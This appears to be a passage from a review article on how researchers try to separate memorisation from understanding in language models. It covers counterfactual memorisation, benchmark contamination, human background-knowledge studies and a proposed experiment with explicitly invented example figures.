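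The last row complicates this interpretation, because a model that switched to anonymised text partway through training got about three quarters of the reading benefit while keeping most of its closed-book knowledge. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice in using the text to work out who is who, or from additional training. Replacing names in the question and document also blocks recall by itself. On FEVER, which tests whether evidence supports a claim, the anonymised-text model's score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 when it received the real names.

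The largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, while current commercial models are trained on trillions. The researchers don't know whether the effect would persist at that scale. They also expect their models to do worse than ordinary ones when no good document is available.

### The price of suppressing stored knowledge

Suppressing stored knowledge can make a document harder to understand. The anonymising program usually gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different labels, so the model must infer from the text alone that they are the same person, without the stored knowledge that would normally link the two names. Switching off attention heads carries a similar risk. Jin and colleagues warn that the same heads may help the model with other tasks.

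A model that follows documents also repeats their errors. In the worked example, context-aware decoding succeeds by replacing the tower's true opening date with the document's false one.

If users could set how much a model relies on stored knowledge for each task, that knowledge would not have to be suppressed permanently. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports evidence of such a control inside models. After training models to follow either the document or their prior knowledge on request, the researchers found a single direction in the models' vectors that reflected this choice. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes it as a continuous knob in one layer. Models that did the task well had a distinct value along this direction for each source, while models that did it poorly did not.

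Such a control suits questions where stored knowledge and the document give competing answers. But a model writing a summary may need both for the same sentence, using stored knowledge to interpret an abbreviation and the document to determine what the sentence can claim.

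## Can memorisation be told apart from understanding?

Researchers can only partly separate memorisation from understanding, because one answer can involve both. They can measure how much a particular text changes a model's output by training models with and without it. Worse performance on unfamiliar documents shows that familiarity helps, but does not show that the model failed to understand them. Most of the evidence below concerns accuracy or recall and bears on fidelity only indirectly.

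### Three definitions

Verbatim extraction means that a model, given part of a text, reproduces what follows word for word. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), for example, the model received the first 25 tokens of a document and had to produce the next 25 exactly.

Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that training on a text makes to a model's performance on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text x as

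mem(x) = E[M(f, x) | x in the training data] − E[M(f, x) | x not in the training data],

where M measures how well a model f does on x, and E is an average over models trained on different random samples of the data. They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. M was the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly.

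Understanding is harder to define. A practical definition is performance that survives changes to surface details:

U(x) = average of M(f, x′) over altered versions x′ of x,

where the altered versions have other names, numbers or wording but require the same reasoning. This leaves aside whether a model grasps meaning as a person does, and the result depends on which changes the researcher makes.

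One output can meet all three definitions. Take the earlier question of how many years separated the liberation of France from the formation of the Fifth Republic. Suppose the training data includes a quiz page with a passage on French history, this question and a one-sentence answer, and that a model shown the passage and question produces exactly that sentence. This is verbatim extraction. Suppose also that models trained on the page answer correctly 98% of the time and models trained without it 90%, so counterfactual memorisation is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. If the models trained on the page still get 88% right after the names and dates change, they can usually do the subtraction too. (These percentages are invented.)

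The definitions can also give different results for the same text. *Train Once, Answer All* reports that a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, completed many documents word for word, especially software licences. A version of the model that had not been trained on those exact sequences still completed a significant fraction of them, presumably because licences resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with news. Two nearly identical articles about stock options had a counterfactual memorisation of only 0.04, because removing one from the training data left many others like it. A notice written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65. Very hard texts also scored low, because even models trained on them could not predict them.

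Counterfactual memorisation of a single document is closer to a measure of training-data overlap than of topical familiarity, because removing one page about Napoleon would hardly change a model's answers about him. To measure familiarity this way, researchers have to remove every relevant document, as Kandpal and colleagues did for a sample of questions.

Training hundreds of models is also expensive. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler version that needs only two. A text counts as memorised if the model trained on it roughly reproduces it and the model trained without it does not.

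### From a familiarity gap to a lack of understanding

The argument that a familiarity gap reveals a lack of understanding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task require the same understanding.
2. The model does worse on the unfamiliar version.
3. A model that understood the text would do equally well on both.
4. Therefore the model does not understand the text, and it succeeds on the familiar version by using memory.

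A gap between a model's scores on factual and fictitious examples does not show memorisation if the two sets contain different questions, because a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. Tighidet and colleagues make this criticism of CofCa, a 2024 benchmark that reported such a gap using different passages and questions for each set. Their own benchmark, MemoReason, avoids this problem by pairing each question with a fictitious counterpart.

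The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. Models did worse on MemoReason's fictitious copies, but Gu and colleagues found no such loss when models had every article they needed.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept about 96% of its accuracy on MemoReason after the changes, so even if premise 3 is right, the gap shows only that a small part of Claude's success depended on familiar details.

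The argument depends mainly on premise 3. The main objection to this premise is that background knowledge is part of comprehension, so a reader who understands what they read may still do better on a familiar subject.

### What human readers do with background knowledge

In a classic experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson, people listened to a passage about washing clothes that began with a vague instruction to "arrange things into different groups". Brod, Werkle-Bergner and Shing (2013) recount in *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory* that people understood and remembered more if they learned the topic beforehand. Everyone already knew how to wash clothes, so the benefit came from being able to use that knowledge while listening.

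In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) compared background knowledge with reading ability. They chose 64 pupils aged about 12 to 14, with 16 in each combination of high or low reading ability and high or low knowledge of baseball. The pupils read a 625-word account of half an inning and retold it in parts. The table shows how many of the account's 197 ideas they recalled on average.

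| | Knew a lot about baseball | Knew little about baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

Knowledge of baseball made a difference of about 64 ideas, and reading ability a difference of about 19. Poor readers who knew baseball also made fewer mistakes acting out the game with wooden figures than good readers who didn't know baseball (0.7 against 2.2).

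Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge can compensate for poor reading. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020), in *Some context on context*, object that the study can't show this, because it excluded pupils with the weakest vocabulary and, with 16 pupils per group, could easily miss an effect of reading ability. The published figures support this objection. The overall test across eight measures found no significant effect of ability, but the good readers' 19-idea advantage in retelling would be significant on its own. The effect of knowledge is much larger and not in dispute.

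Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989) tested comprehension more directly in a larger study, *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*. They gave 576 children a story about a football match. The story left out some information and contradicted itself in places, for example by describing the hero as fast and later as slow. Children who knew more about football remembered more details, drew more correct inferences and noticed more of the contradictions. In the fifth year of school, the children who knew more drew about 2.4 of 3 inferences, compared with 1.4 for the others.

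Premise 3 is therefore false of people, at least as stated. People also make the errors that familiarity might cause in models. In *The Dark Side of Expertise* (Castel, McCabe and colleagues, 2007), 40 students memorised 11 animal names that were also names of American football teams. Students who knew more about football recalled more of the names, but they also more often "recalled" eagles, panthers and cardinals, which were not on the list. These false memories resemble extrinsic errors. *Learning New Information from Text* describes something closer to an intrinsic error, in which children relied on their existing beliefs even when a text contradicted them.

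Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, suggest that such mistakes come from confusion about sources rather than weak memory. Sports fans often thought they had seen a logo in the experiment when they only knew it from elsewhere. Fans did better on their own sport when the experiment used new photographs of matches, so knowing the subject helped when they couldn't have seen the particular item before.

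But the comparison with people fails in several ways:

- The pupils who knew little about baseball lacked general knowledge, such as the rules. A fictitious copy of a passage about France leaves general knowledge about republics and wars as useful as before and removes only knowledge of particular facts.
- The pupils had to retell the account from memory, whereas a model has the document in its prompt throughout. Some of the pupils' difficulty may have been in remembering rather than understanding.
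- None of the pupils had read the account before. A model may have seen a Wikipedia introduction many times in training.

The closest human comparison is a test in which only the names change. When Jiang and Ferraro changed the names in stories, people's accuracy changed far less than the models'. Background knowledge is a good reason to expect some gap between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, but it doesn't fully justify a model's worse performance on unfamiliar ones when the document contains everything needed to answer.

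### What each design can separate

The table compares the main ways of testing whether a result depends on familiarity or overlap.

| Design | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar datasets | Which models take the test and how researchers score them | Differences in difficulty, length, style and answer keys |
| Texts newer than the model | Exposure to the exact document | Familiarity with the subject, repeated older passages, and differences between old and new texts |
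| Fictitious counterparts | The task and most of the wording | Whether a familiar subject or a familiar text helped, and whether invented names are harder |
| Search of the training data | Whether the exact wording was there | Paraphrases, translations, and whether the text affected the output |
| Texts planted at random in training | Everything except exposure to the text | The effect of familiarity, unless that varies too, and whether commercial models behave the same way |

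Most comparisons of news with medicine have the weaknesses in the top row, as does the comparison of REPLIQA's invented documents with TriviaQA.

An overlap between test and training data does not necessarily show where a model's answer came from. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) examines a model that translates Egyptian inscriptions into German. For 16 test items, the exact expected translation also occurred in the training data, but for 10 of them, at least one match belonged to an almost entirely different inscription. The phrase "Werde gekocht", an instruction to cook something, occurred 87 times because ancient recipes often reuse the same wording. The model may have learned to translate a common formula, or just to write a common German sentence whenever a text looked like a recipe.

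Researchers can combine designs to cover some of the gaps. *What Improves During Pretraining* (2026) both searched for exact overlap and compared models trained on data from before and after a test's release. Neither check suggested that leaked questions were the main explanation for its results.

### Texts planted in training

Planting texts at random in a model's training data is the most direct way to measure counterfactual memorisation, because the included texts then differ only by chance from those left out. Kocyigit and colleagues planted translations this way. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly planted a wider range of material and published the models for others to study.

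Researchers trained standard models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on only ordinary web text, and matching models on the same text with book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other material added. They chose at random whether each of the added texts appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens.

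The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set gave a Wikipedia passage a detectably higher probability after training on four copies of it, but did not reproduce passages word for word more often until there were 16 copies. Testing only for verbatim extraction would therefore have missed the effect of four copies. The same number of copies had less effect in a training set five times as large, so counterfactual memorisation depends on the rest of the training data as well as on the text.

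By the practical definition above, some of the models memorised test questions without understanding the task. WinoGrande is a set of sentences with a blank and two possible answers. Many come in pairs that differ by a word or two, which reverses the answer. For example, one sentence might say that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because the ____ is too large, and its twin that the ____ is too small. When the training data included one sentence of a pair, the models did worse on its twin than on sentences they had never seen. They also did worse when a planted question appeared in a new format.

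Biographies gave a different result. Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When the number of copies was high, the larger model was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone if it had trained on paraphrases. Varied wording apparently helped it store the facts in a form it could use in other contexts. But training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark, did not help models answer the original questions.

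### Paraphrased test questions

A model can become good at a particular test without memorising its answers or learning a general skill. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* using semantic duplicates, training examples that share a test question's underlying problem but not its wording. They gave Olmo 3 7B, an open model, extra training on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They then tested it on both halves and on TrueDetective, a related set of detective puzzles.

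| Extra training | Half with duplicates | Other half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |

The model improved just as much on questions whose duplicates it had not seen, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. But it did not improve on the related detective puzzles, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. A researcher who altered only names and wording might therefore conclude that the model understood the task, and might conclude the opposite after switching to the detective puzzles.

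The evidence that the improvement was shallow is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. Random guessing would score about 24% on TrueDetective, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any benefit. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on semantic duplicates also raised the score on a related test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The extra training included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which may have taught the model a method as well as answers. This could partly explain why it generalised when Wei and colleagues' models mostly did not.

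Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. When they added duplicates of half the MuSR test at that rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than versions trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version without duplicates got worse during training.

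These tests show that a document's wording can be new to a model even when the task is very familiar. They test problem-solving, so they don't show whether semantic duplicates make a summary more or less faithful.

### An experiment that varies both

To separate topical familiarity from training-data overlap, an experiment must vary them independently. In Hubble, which comes close to this, Wei and colleagues randomly planted passages from popular and unpopular books in the training data. They expected the models to memorise passages from popular books better because those books are discussed more on the web. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference and the larger ones only a slight one. But popular books may differ from unpopular ones in style, and the researchers measured how well the models recalled the passages, not how faithfully they summarised them.

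A fuller version could assign familiarity at random too:

1. Invent 400 towns. For each one, write a report and 50 background articles that contain none of the report's facts.
2. Divide the towns at random into four groups of 100. Add both the report and the background articles to the training data for one group, only the articles for another, only the report for another, and neither for the last. Use unrelated text to keep the total length equal.
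3. Train four models, rotating the groups so that every report appears once in each condition.
4. Give every model all 400 reports, ask it to summarise them using only the text, and have people count the errors.

Suppose the results are as follows, per 100 claims in the summaries. All the numbers are invented.

| Subject | Report in training data? | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | Supported claims |
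|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | No | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| Unfamiliar | Yes | 8 | 2 | 90 |
| Familiar | No | 5 | 6 | 89 |
| Familiar | Yes | 2 | 4 | 94 |

The main effect of familiarity is the average for familiar subjects minus the average for unfamiliar ones:

(89 + 94)/2 − (88 + 90)/2 = 91.5 − 89 = +2.5.

The main effect of overlap compares reports that were in the training data with those that were not:

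(90 + 94)/2 − (88 + 89)/2 = 92 − 88.5 = +3.5.

The interaction is the effect of overlap on familiar subjects minus its effect on unfamiliar ones:

(94 − 89) − (90 − 88) = 5 − 2 = +3.

In this example, training on a report raises fidelity more when the town is familiar (5 points) than when it is unfamiliar (2 points). These differences are the average counterfactual memorisation in each group, with fidelity as the measure M. An experimenter who compared only familiar, seen reports with unfamiliar, unseen ones would find a gap of 94 − 88 = 6 points, but could not tell how much of it came from familiarity and how much from training on the report.

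The single fidelity score also hides most of the effect of familiarity. Among reports that were not in the training data, familiarity raises the score by only one point, from 88 to 89. But intrinsic errors, where the model misreads the source, fall from 10 to 5, while extrinsic errors, where it adds something the source doesn't contain, rise from 2 to 6.

To test for memorisation, the researchers could then change some names and dates in each report and repeat the task. If repetition is the only reason a model does better on reports it has seen, that advantage should disappear, and its errors should often contain the old details. If the advantage remains, training on the report must have taught the model something that still helps when the details change.

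The interaction would be the hardest result to measure. If the four averages are independent and equally precise, the interaction's margin of error is twice that of a main effect, so measuring it as precisely would take about four times as many towns.
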